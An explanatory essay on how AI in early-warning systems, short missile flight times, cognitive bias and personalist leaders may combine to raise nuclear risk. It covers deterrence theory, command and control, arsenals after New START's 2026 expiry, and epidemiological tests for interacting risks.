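# How AI, short decision times, miscalculation and personalist leaders combine to raise the risk of nuclear war

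## How nuclear deterrence works and how it can fail

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It has shaped relations between the major powers since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and ended the American nuclear monopoly. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and Japan could not retaliate in kind. People have long disagreed about whether that record reflects sound deterrence or a good deal of luck. The dispute has sharpened because several trends now affect the same few decisions: artificial intelligence (AI) in warning and targeting, faster missiles, misjudgment under pressure, and leaders whom no one around them can restrain. Rose McDermott, a political scientist, argues in a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*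 that these trends are more dangerous together than apart.

### Retaliation and the fear of surprise

A threat to retaliate is credible only if the country making it could still retaliate after being attacked. In his 1959 essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror", the RAND Corporation analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that a nuclear force had to survive the first strike, receive an order, reach enemy territory and get through the defences there. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers are the most likely to survive such a strike because they are hard to find.

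The economist and Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling asked what happens when neither side wants a war but each suspects the other of preparing one. His example, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. The burglar may only want to leave. But he may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he can guess what the burglar is thinking.

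Whether a government sees an advantage in striking first depends on three quantities: the loss it expects from a war that it starts (S), the larger loss it expects from a war that the enemy starts (R), and the probability, in its own estimate, that the enemy is about to strike (p). Its expected loss is p × R if it waits and S if it strikes, so striking first looks better when p exceeds S/R. To use purely illustrative numbers, if a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, S might be 40 and R 100. By this calculation, a government that thought an attack 45 per cent likely would do better to strike. If most of the enemy's missiles are on submarines that nobody can find, a first strike reduces the loss very little. S might then be 95, and the government should wait unless it is almost certain that an attack is coming. The enemy is making the same calculation, and both sides know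 it, so a low threshold on one side raises p on the other.

Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear rivals deter each other and neither gains by using nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. In the arithmetic above, S is close to R for both rivals. Schelling concluded that a missile accurate enough to destroy the enemy's missiles makes both sides less safe, while one that would survive an attack but can hit only cities makes both safer. Many people find this conclusion perverse.

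Governments never fully accepted this. Francis Gavin, writing on Schelling in the roundtable, notes that the United States has never truly agreed to be deterred, and that its Cold War planners wanted to be able to win a nuclear war. Such planning relies on counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. The purpose of counterforce is "damage limitation". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) defines this as the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces by destroying them pre-emptively on the ground, intercepting them in the air or disabling them by other means, and calls the requirement a key driver of arms racing. In August 2026 the Pentagon was planning guidance that would reportedly give less weight to damage limitation and more to limited nuclear strikes in regional wars.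 Relying less on counterforce should reduce a rival's fear of a disarming attack, but having more options for limited use may make a small first strike easier to order.

### What the theory asks of a leader

Critics often fault deterrence theory for assuming that leaders are rational. Deterrence requires little rationality in peacetime but much more in a crisis. In peacetime, a leader only has to believe that an attack would bring destruction on his own country, and want to avoid that. In a crisis, he must also estimate p reasonably well from ambiguous evidence about an opponent who is trying to guess his intentions, and then compare two catastrophes before any incoming missiles could land.

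The roundtable's *Introduction* cites behavioural research to call the presumption of rationality untenable. People who are short of time fall back on mental shortcuts, and leaders may also be old, ill or under great stress. This conclusion seems too strong for peacetime deterrence, since someone who reasons badly about probabilities can still fear annihilation. But it is hard to dispute in a crisis, because frightened people tend to misjudge the probability that an enemy is about to attack.

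Schelling's theory does not require leaders to be perfectly rational, either. He thought that a government could deter with a "threat that leaves something to chance", by letting a crisis become so dangerous that either side might lose control of it. Vladimir Putin's decision to put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime" early in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this description. The political scientist Janice Stein, whose work the *Introduction* cites, argues that by exploiting uncertainty Putin led the Biden administration to signal more clearly which weapons it would not supply. So the method can work, at least in part, but only because the danger is real. A leader who uses it accepts some risk of a war he does not want.

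Recent cases do not show how far leaders can be trusted to stop in time. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a statement by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Deterrence may have held, or India may have taken a risk that a more cautious nuclear-armed state would have avoided. Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, warned in the same statement that we can no longer assume that leaders in authoritarian systems will receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis, or act rationally on it.

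### Four routes to nuclear use

Deterrence fails when nuclear weapons are used despite the threat of retaliation, whether by choice, misjudgment or accident. It can fail in four main ways.

- Deliberate first strike: a government uses nuclear weapons because it expects to gain by it, as the Biden administration seriously feared that Russia would do on the battlefield in Ukraine in the autumn of 2022.
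- Pre-emptive strike: a government sees its rival's mobile missiles leave their garrisons during a crisis, concludes that an attack is hours away, and fires at them first.
- Mistaken retaliation: a state answers an attack that is not happening, as might have begun in 1962 at Volk airfield in Wisconsin, had an officer not recognised a false war alarm before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.
- Unauthorised use: a missile crew or field commander with working codes fires without an order from anyone entitled to give one.

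A leader who strikes pre-emptively knows that the enemy has not launched yet, while one who retaliates by mistake thinks that enemy missiles are already on their way, and so may feel that he is not starting a war.

A state can also enter one of these routes through inadvertent escalation, when deliberate acts affect the opponent in ways nobody intended. Many satellites, communications networks and missile launchers serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker trying to blind an enemy's conventional army may destroy a satellite that also watches for nuclear attack, and the enemy may mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike.

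Doubt about second-strike capability links these routes. The *Introduction* describes how that doubt could grow without any new nuclear weapon. Better surveillance, cyber operations and precise conventional missiles might put even mobile launchers and submarines at some risk, and an attacker might bet that the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with a nuclear one. A government in that position has several ways to reassure itself, each with drawbacks. It can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed but exposes the country to false alarms. It can let commanders in the field fire if they lose contact with the capital, which gives more people the means to start a nuclear war. It can also plan to strike first.

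The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". Leaders want their weapons always to fire when properly ordered and never to fire otherwise. Measures that help achieve one goal tend to make the other harder to achieve.

### From sensor to order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and give nuclear orders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions that American doctrine assigns to it: managing the forces, planning for their use, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, argues that a head of state's decision is meant to come at the end of a long process involving many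 interdependent systems, and he objects to the popular picture of a single dramatic choice. Leaders might have days or weeks to decide, but would have only minutes under launch on warning.

The American system is the best documented, and it would respond to a missile attack roughly as follows. Infrared sensors on satellites in high orbits detect the heat of rocket engines soon after ignition. They show where the missiles came from, how many there are and roughly which way they are heading, but only while the engines burn. The missiles then coast through space without hot exhaust. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England detect them again when they rise above the horizon, and track them well enough to predict where they will land. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado compare the reports, check for faulty equipment, consider whether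 world events make an attack plausible, and state how confident they are that the threat is real.

If the threat looks serious, the military calls a conference that links the president with the defence secretary, the head of US Strategic Command and other advisers. They describe the attack and the options for a response. The president may consult anyone but needs nobody's consent. To give the order, he proves his identity with a code from a card and names an option, and a command centre sends the order to the forces as a short coded message. The launch crews check the message against codes they keep locked up. At least two officers must act together to fire, and a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

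"Dual phenomenology" is the rule that two different kinds of sensor should agree before anyone treats a warning as an attack. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so something that causes a false alarm in one should not cause a false alarm in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each gives a false alarm in one hour out of every thousand. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour only once in a million hours. This calculation no longer holds if the errors share a cause, such as a fault in a computer that handles both streams of data. The radar also detects the missile later than the satellite does, and waiting for it uses up part of the decision window, the minutes a leader has between a usable warning and the last moment at which an order can take effect.

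Not every nuclear-armed state can apply such a rule. China's early-warning system is still under development, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook. Even a mature system is less self-contained than the sequence suggests. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many other networks and sensors feed into them or could. An error can start far from the president's conference and be mistaken for fact by the time it gets there.

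### Arsenals and limits in 2026

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A short decision window matters most for these weapons. Russia and the United States together hold about 83 per cent of the usable stockpile. China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

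Until February 2026, the New START treaty, signed by Russia and the United States in 2010, capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It also provided for 18 short-notice inspections a year, but these stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. After that, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*, American officials detected no Russian breakout from the limits but could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

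New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, and President Donald Trump had called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, denied that the two governments had any informal understanding, saying "I know of no such agreement" (RFE/RL, *New START*). The countries with the two largest arsenals are therefore left with only a conditional Russian promise, which nobody can verify by inspection.

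The United States and Russia could each expand their deployed arsenals fairly quickly. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries deployed as many as they could, which FAS thinks highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

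For the four routes, the loss of New START's rules may matter more than the loss of its limits on weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that the treaty banned each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance, and that this ban lapsed with the treaty. If something now disturbs or blinds an early-warning satellite, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Inspections and data exchanges had also let each side check its worst guesses about the other.

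China has never accepted a limit on its strategic weapons, and in February it again refused to join disarmament talks. Its position may have softened since. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their joint statement affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, but it contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. It also set no timetable, and Putin said that it had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*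 (2026).

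## What it means for risks to compound

In her essay for the roundtable, *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), McDermott argues that three things endanger deterrence: rapid advances in technologies such as AI and hypersonic missiles, the ingrained psychological biases of people, including leaders, and the spread of personalist leaders among states that have or want nuclear weapons. Personalist leaders have so much personal control over appointments, security forces and policy that no institution can check or remove them. Together, she writes, these three "constitute more of a risk than any of these forces in isolation", and their interaction could make deterrence fail where one of them alone might not.

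McDermott supports this claim with argument, not measurement. She draws on psychological research into four biases, including overconfidence, and reasons about how they would affect a leader whom nobody dares to contradict. She does not compare crises in which the factors occurred separately with crises in which they coincided, and could hardly have done so, since no crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear war. Read literally, the claim could be true even if no factor made another worse, just as a car with worn tyres and a broken headlight is more dangerous than a car with only one of these faults. The more interesting claim is that the combination adds danger beyond what the factors contribute separately.

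### How one factor can bear on another

In some of McDermott's examples, one factor causes another. Fast missiles leave leaders less time to decide, and people with little time rely on quick, intuitive judgment, so the missiles produce some of the bias. Counting the missiles and the hurried judgment as separate dangers would count part of the danger twice.

In other examples, one factor strengthens another's effect. This is interaction in the strict sense, meaning that the effect of one risk factor depends on the presence or level of another. Overconfidence is common in all kinds of people, but a prime minister who has to win over a cabinet will probably hear objections to a reckless plan, while a dictator surrounded by sycophants probably won't. Even if both are equally overconfident, the dictator's overconfidence is more likely to end in an attack.

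Factors can also occur together because they share a cause. According to McDermott, personalist leaders surround themselves with loyalists rather than competent technocrats. That habit could give a country both a badly designed warning system and timid advisers. Someone who saw both faults in many countries might wrongly conclude that one caused the other.

The right remedy depends on how the risks are related. If short warning causes hasty judgment, longer warning will reduce the haste. If advisers willing to object would stop a leader from acting on a false alarm, appointing such advisers makes false alarms less dangerous. But if the way a leader appoints people produces both faulty warning systems and timid advisers, a new warning system will leave the timid advisers in place.

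### The tests for interaction

Epidemiologists have exact tests for whether two causes of a disease are worse in combination. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) starts from four risks: the risk with neither cause (p₀₀), with only the first (p₁₀), with only the second (p₀₁) and with both (p₁₁).

On the additive scale, the measure is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, which is above zero when the two factors together add more to the baseline than the sum of what each adds alone. On the multiplicative scale, the measure is (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁), which is above one when the two together multiply the baseline by more than the product of their separate effects.

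The numbers in this table are purely illustrative. They could stand for the chances in 10,000 that a crisis ends in nuclear use.

| | Factor B absent | Factor B present |
|---|---|---|
| **Factor A absent** | 1 | 3 |
| **Factor A present** | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the baseline risk is 1, factor A alone raises it to 2, factor B alone raises it to 3, and both together raise it to 6. If the effects added up, the combined risk would be 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so there is an interaction of 2 on the additive scale. But A doubles the baseline and B triples it. Since 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. Whether these risks compound therefore depends on which scale the analyst uses.

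VanderWeele and Knol cite a lung cancer study in which the risk was 0.11 per cent for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone and 4.5 per cent with both. Adding the separate effects gives about 1.5 per cent and multiplying them gives about 5.8 per cent, so the actual risk fell between the two. VanderWeele and Knol point out that two factors which both have an effect must interact on at least one of these scales, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum, the product or both. Saying that AI and short warning times "interact", without specifying the scale, therefore tells readers little more than that each of them matters.

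The additive scale is usually the better guide for deciding what to do, because it measures the number of cases. On the figures above, removing asbestos from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 lung cancers, against about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers, even though asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by more than a smoker's. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson, 2023) quotes the STROBE statement, a guideline for reporting medical studies, as describing a consensus in favour of the additive scale for such decisions.

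Risks compound when several factors together add more risk than the sum of what each would add alone. In the illustrative table, factors A and B together add 5 to the baseline risk. Removing A lowers the risk by 3 if B is present, but only by 1 if B is absent. Removing B when A is present lowers it by 4. The reductions of 3 and 4 total 7, more than the 5 that the factors added, because 2 of those 5 points require both factors and disappear when either is removed. So nobody can divide the blame for a compound risk among AI, missiles and leaders in shares that add up to 100 per cent.

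The size of an interaction can also depend on how much of each factor is present. Cutting the decision window from 60 minutes to 50 might not change how much harm a faulty AI system could do, while cutting it from 10 minutes to 5 might greatly increase that harm. An effect can change direction, which VanderWeele and Knol call a "crossover" interaction. For example, a good AI warning system might lower the risk of war by giving a cautious government more time to think, but raise it by making a reckless government more confident about striking.

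Even a clear statistical interaction between two factors doesn't show that changing one would change the effect of the other. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug whose effect varies with hair colour only because hair colour is associated with a gene that matters, so dyeing someone's hair would not change how the drug works. Similarly, if false alarms proved more dangerous under personalist leaders, the reason might be that many of these leaders rule newer nuclear states with poorer sensors. Replacing the leader would then not reduce the danger, because the sensors would be no better.

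Nobody can run these tests on nuclear war itself, because they require estimates of four risks and forecasters cannot agree on one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 per cent down to 0.000000005 per cent, a spread of about seven orders of magnitude. Estimates that vary this much could not distinguish a risk of 4 from a risk of 6.

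Researchers can at least study the kinds of judgment that might lead to a war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online survey experiments about an imaginary war with Iran that poses a dilemma like the one President Harry Truman faced at the end of the Second World War. The experiments examined how political identity, punitive tendencies and gender affect people's preferences about using nuclear weapons, and the article concludes that much depends on "context, cognition, and personal idiosyncrasies". A similar survey could test whether one factor modifies another, such as whether a short deadline sways punitive people more than others, although its respondents would not be facing a real missile attack or a dictator.

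### Risk factors and scenarios

A risk factor raises the probability of an outcome across all the ways it could happen, and a scenario is one of those ways. Suppose a personalist leader faces hypersonic missiles in a crisis, his AI warning system falsely reports an attack, his advisers keep quiet, and he launches a nuclear strike. If, for illustration, these four steps have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, each given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 1 in 2,000, and adding more detail can only lower it.

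Adding a condition to a scenario can't make it more likely, but people tend to feel that it does. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, and they reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high. The second estimate was higher because the invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine.

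A causal link seems to account for much of people's tendency to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake. Stories of compound nuclear risk explain how one thing leads to another, so they are full of causal links and will tend to sound likelier than they are.

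McDermott makes a similar point with a 1989 study by the psychologist Scott Plous. By her account, people rated a nuclear war that followed a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO as more likely than a nuclear war in general. Plous's own account, in his chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, does not mention this comparison and describes a different error. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he gave versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people. Some first said whether they thought the probability of an American–Soviet nuclear war was above or below 1 per cent. Others answered the same question about 90 per cent, or 99 per cent in one version, and a third group saw no number. Everyone then gave a best estimate. Compared with the group that saw no number, people who saw 1 per cent gave lower estimates and people who saw 90 or 99 per cent gave higher ones. Familiarity with nuclear issues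 and worry about nuclear war did not seem to matter.

Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters are thus better evidence for McDermott's point about stories. Plous's result is a reason to distrust people's estimates of nuclear risk, including the low ones. He warns that talking about best or worst cases can shift people's estimates without their noticing.

The total risk could still be large. People who overrate one detailed story may also underrate the number of other ways things could go wrong. Plous gives the example of birthdays. Most people guess that a group needs about 183 members for an even chance that two share a birthday, but 23 are enough, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any of those pairs could match. Similarly, if a thousand different chains of events each had a hypothetical 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, the total risk for that year would be about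 1 in 100. McDermott's claim about risk factors could therefore be right even if every particular story told in support of it is very unlikely.

### Are accidents inevitable?

A large technical system resembles that room of 23 people, because each new part can affect all the parts already there. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them. He called such accidents "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent.

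Normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action in it, according to *Normal Accidents*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). It is tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetabling mistake can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A system needs both properties for failures to combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents* notes that even an unexpected interaction between several failures does not cause a normal accident if people have enough time to fix the problem.

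In this theory, then, complexity and coupling interact. Complexity does far more harm when coupling is tight, and launch on warning makes coupling very tight. Perrow also doubted the usual remedy of adding alarms and safeguards, since these add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons. He found that backup devices in complex organisations often bring hidden "common-mode" failures, in which one fault disables several protections at once. In the earlier illustration of satellite and radar warnings, independent errors coincided only once in a million hours. A shared fault that misled both sensors once in 10,000 hours would make a joint false alarm about a hundred times more likely, though the second sensor would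 still appear to add protection. Sagan also argued that politics within these organisations limits how much they learn from accidents and near-accidents, because people have their own interests to protect.

Sagan found evidence of such near-accidents in formerly classified archives. In 1962, a bear intruded on a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, hundreds of kilometres from Volk airfield. According to the *Introduction*, this set off intruder alerts at bases across the region, but at Volk the wrong alarm sounded, falsely signalling war.

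A rival school disagrees that such accidents are unavoidable. Its researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features the school thinks they share: independent backup channels, constant training, a strong safety culture, learning from near-misses, and authority for the people closest to a problem to act quickly. On this view, good management has helped prevent accidental nuclear war since 1945.

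The incident at Volk fits both theories. The alarm spread in a way nobody had planned for, as Perrow would expect, and an officer on the spot noticed the mistake and stopped the aircraft, as should happen in a highly reliable organisation. The record as a whole cannot show which theory is right, because even a yearly risk of 1 in 200 would give about a two-in-three chance of no accidental war in 80 years. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both schools in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, and argue that the lessons of high reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

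The optimists' argument is particularly hard to apply to nuclear forces. Nobody can practise a real nuclear crisis the way an aircraft carrier's crew can practise landings every day and learn from the bad ones. Giving authority to the people closest to the problem is sensible if it lets an officer cancel an alarm, but dangerous if it lets him fire a missile. Sagan expected states just beginning to develop nuclear forces to run even greater risks of accident than the United States had. Personalist rule could add to those risks, because a safety culture depends on subordinates reporting mistakes, and officers who fear for their jobs or lives have good reason to hide them.

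## The decision window and what time pressure does to judgment

Perrow's theory makes time the difference between a fault that people can correct and one that runs away from them. For a leader told that missiles are coming, that time is the decision window:

W = T − (d + a + c + o)

Here T is the missile's flight time, and the other terms are the minutes needed to detect the launch (d), assess the warning (a), reach and brief the leader (c), and send an order and get missiles out of their silos (o). W is a small difference between larger numbers, so a modest change in any of them can double it or reduce it to zero.

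### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

An intercontinental missile takes 30 to 35 minutes to fly an ordinary path of 9,000 to 10,000 km. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) describes what the American warning system would do in that time.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket's hot exhaust |
| 1–4 | Analysts work out the launch site, the type of rocket and its path |
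| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are and notify their commanders |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10 | Radars detect the warheads, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates with the advisers |
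| 30 | The warheads explode |

Detection takes one minute, assessment three, and reaching and briefing the president six. If the order and the launch need the last 13 of the 30 minutes, seven are left for deliberation. The order and the launch probably need less than 13, since Wright and Fetter judge that the United States could still launch a response to an attack that took only 20 minutes. A president might therefore have rather more than seven minutes to deliberate, though no one could tell him exactly how many.

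Getting people on the line takes longer than any other step before the decision, but in a crisis the advisers might already be together. If that saved four minutes, for example, the president would have 11 minutes to decide instead of seven, without any change to the missiles.

A missile fired from a submarine near the coast allows much less time. Over short distances, the flight time on the most fuel-efficient path is roughly √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a submarine 2,000 km from its target, this gives about 640 seconds, or a little under 11 minutes. The slow start while the engines burn adds a minute or so, so 12 minutes is a reasonable illustrative total. On the American timetable, the briefing ends at minute 10. The president would then have two minutes to choose, send the order and have the missiles launched,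 which leaves effectively no time to decide.

Wright and Fetter estimate that with less than about ten minutes of warning, the United States might be unable to move the president to safety or to decide on retaliation and carry it out. To cause this, an attacker might need only five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, aimed at places such as the White House, the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Command. Wright and Fetter think a government would consider such a risky attack only if it already believed that an American nuclear strike was likely.

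Their paper is mainly about a weapon that enters a low orbit and comes down before completing it. The Soviet Union declared such a system operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982, and a Chinese test in 2021 revived interest in it. The weapon could arrive 20 minutes after launch. Radars would not detect it until about minute 15, and nobody could predict its target accurately until its braking rocket stopped, two minutes before impact. Because American doctrine applies the two-sensor rule to any launch of silo missiles on warning, the president would have to wait for radar confirmation, which would come about five minutes before the explosions.

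### Which countries would have to hurry

Writers use the terms for these choices inconsistently. In a talk announced by Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, uses "launch-under-attack" for what the Pentagon would call "launch on warning". Other writers reserve "launch under attack" for a launch after the first warheads have exploded. "Retaliation after impact" is a clearer name for waiting until the attack has landed.

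Russia, like the United States, keeps the option of launching on warning. Its published doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and a revision in November 2024 added mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones that cross the Russian border. For most of 2015, however, Russia had no working early-warning satellites and depended on radar. On the American timetable, that would move the first warning from minute 1 to minute 10, a loss larger than the president's whole period of deliberation. Russia also has ways to avoid hurrying. Some of its missiles are on mobile launchers or submarines, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, partly to let leaders wait, that would pass on a launch order if an attack killed them.

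China long relied on retaliation after impact but is now moving towards launch on warning, a capability the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike". According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, about as fast as the American system. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a real counterstrike would require. They have also probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the roughly 320 silos built in three desert fields since 2020.

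Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has everything it needs for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture. But launching on warning requires missiles with warheads already installed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, and that Xi Jinping, who has been purging the commanders of his missile force, is unlikely to hand warheads over to the military in normal times. They also say that they can reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. The two positions are compatible if China has made warheads for the silos but not yet installed them. In that case, it could not launch on warning of a surprise attack in peacetime. It could do so in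 a crisis, after crews had installed the warheads, but that is also when officers would be most likely to believe a false alarm.

It is less clear what China would require before firing. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that it probably has no equivalent of the American two-sensor rule, and that it prefers technical remedies for false alarms to political or regulatory ones that might slow its reaction. The Pentagon's account of Chinese radars does not contradict this, because a country can have two kinds of sensor without requiring confirmation from both before it fires.

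China's motive seems to be fear for its own forces. Using Chinese-language sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that worry about American counterforce and missile defences has driven the expansion, and that weaknesses in readiness and in the submarine force still limit it. In November 2025 Beijing repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Some American officials believe it has abandoned that pledge. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) treats this as a worst-case assumption that is possible but not necessarily the most likely. Launch on warning is consistent with the pledge if the attack is real, but if China launches on a false alarm, it will have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was keeping the pledge.

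India and Pakistan would have almost no time to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. New Delhi is about 690 km from Islamabad, and the same rough formula gives a flight time of a little over six minutes, or about seven with the engine burn. Seven minutes into the American sequence, staff would still be trying to reach the president's advisers. Neither country is known to have early-warning satellites, and analysts have generally believed that both keep many of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Launch on warning is therefore hardly feasible for either, and faster missiles would change little. The time pressure falls on earlier decisions about whether to fit warheads, move launchers out of their bases or, for a government that expects to lose its weapons, strike first. Pakistan has never ruled out first use, and India has a no-first-use policy with exceptions.

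### Speed or posture

Many critics of launch on warning argue that the time pressure comes from the policy more than from the speed of the missiles. A government that wants to launch its silo missiles before they are destroyed must decide before the incoming warheads land, but one that relies on submarines at sea can wait until after impact, because those weapons will survive the attack. Its time to decide then depends on how long the submarines and the people who command them can last, and no longer on the missiles' flight time.

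A British prime minister has longer to decide than an American president, even though Russian missiles could reach London sooner than Washington. The Russian missile field that lies 7,500 km from Washington is only about 2,250 km from London, for which the formula gives a flight time of about 11 minutes. The prime minister has no reason to decide in that time, because Britain's entire nuclear force is on submarines, one of which is always at sea. The government has said that its missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. Each prime minister also writes letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

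American submarines would give a president much the same freedom. Wright and Fetter find it "extremely difficult to imagine" an attack that destroyed a large fraction of American nuclear forces, because those forces are spread among silos, bombers and submarines. The deadline at minute 17 applies to the roughly 400 missiles in silos. A president who let it pass might lose those missiles but could still retaliate.

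People who defend launch on warning have serious replies. American officials describe it as an option, not a commitment, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States does not depend on it for a credible response. Defenders also argue that the option deters attack. An attacker could fire hundreds of warheads at silos that are empty by the time they arrive, and that risk should discourage a first strike. Defenders add that better sensors or AI might make submarines easier to find. A country that had given up the option to launch its silo-based missiles on warning could then have little to fall back on.

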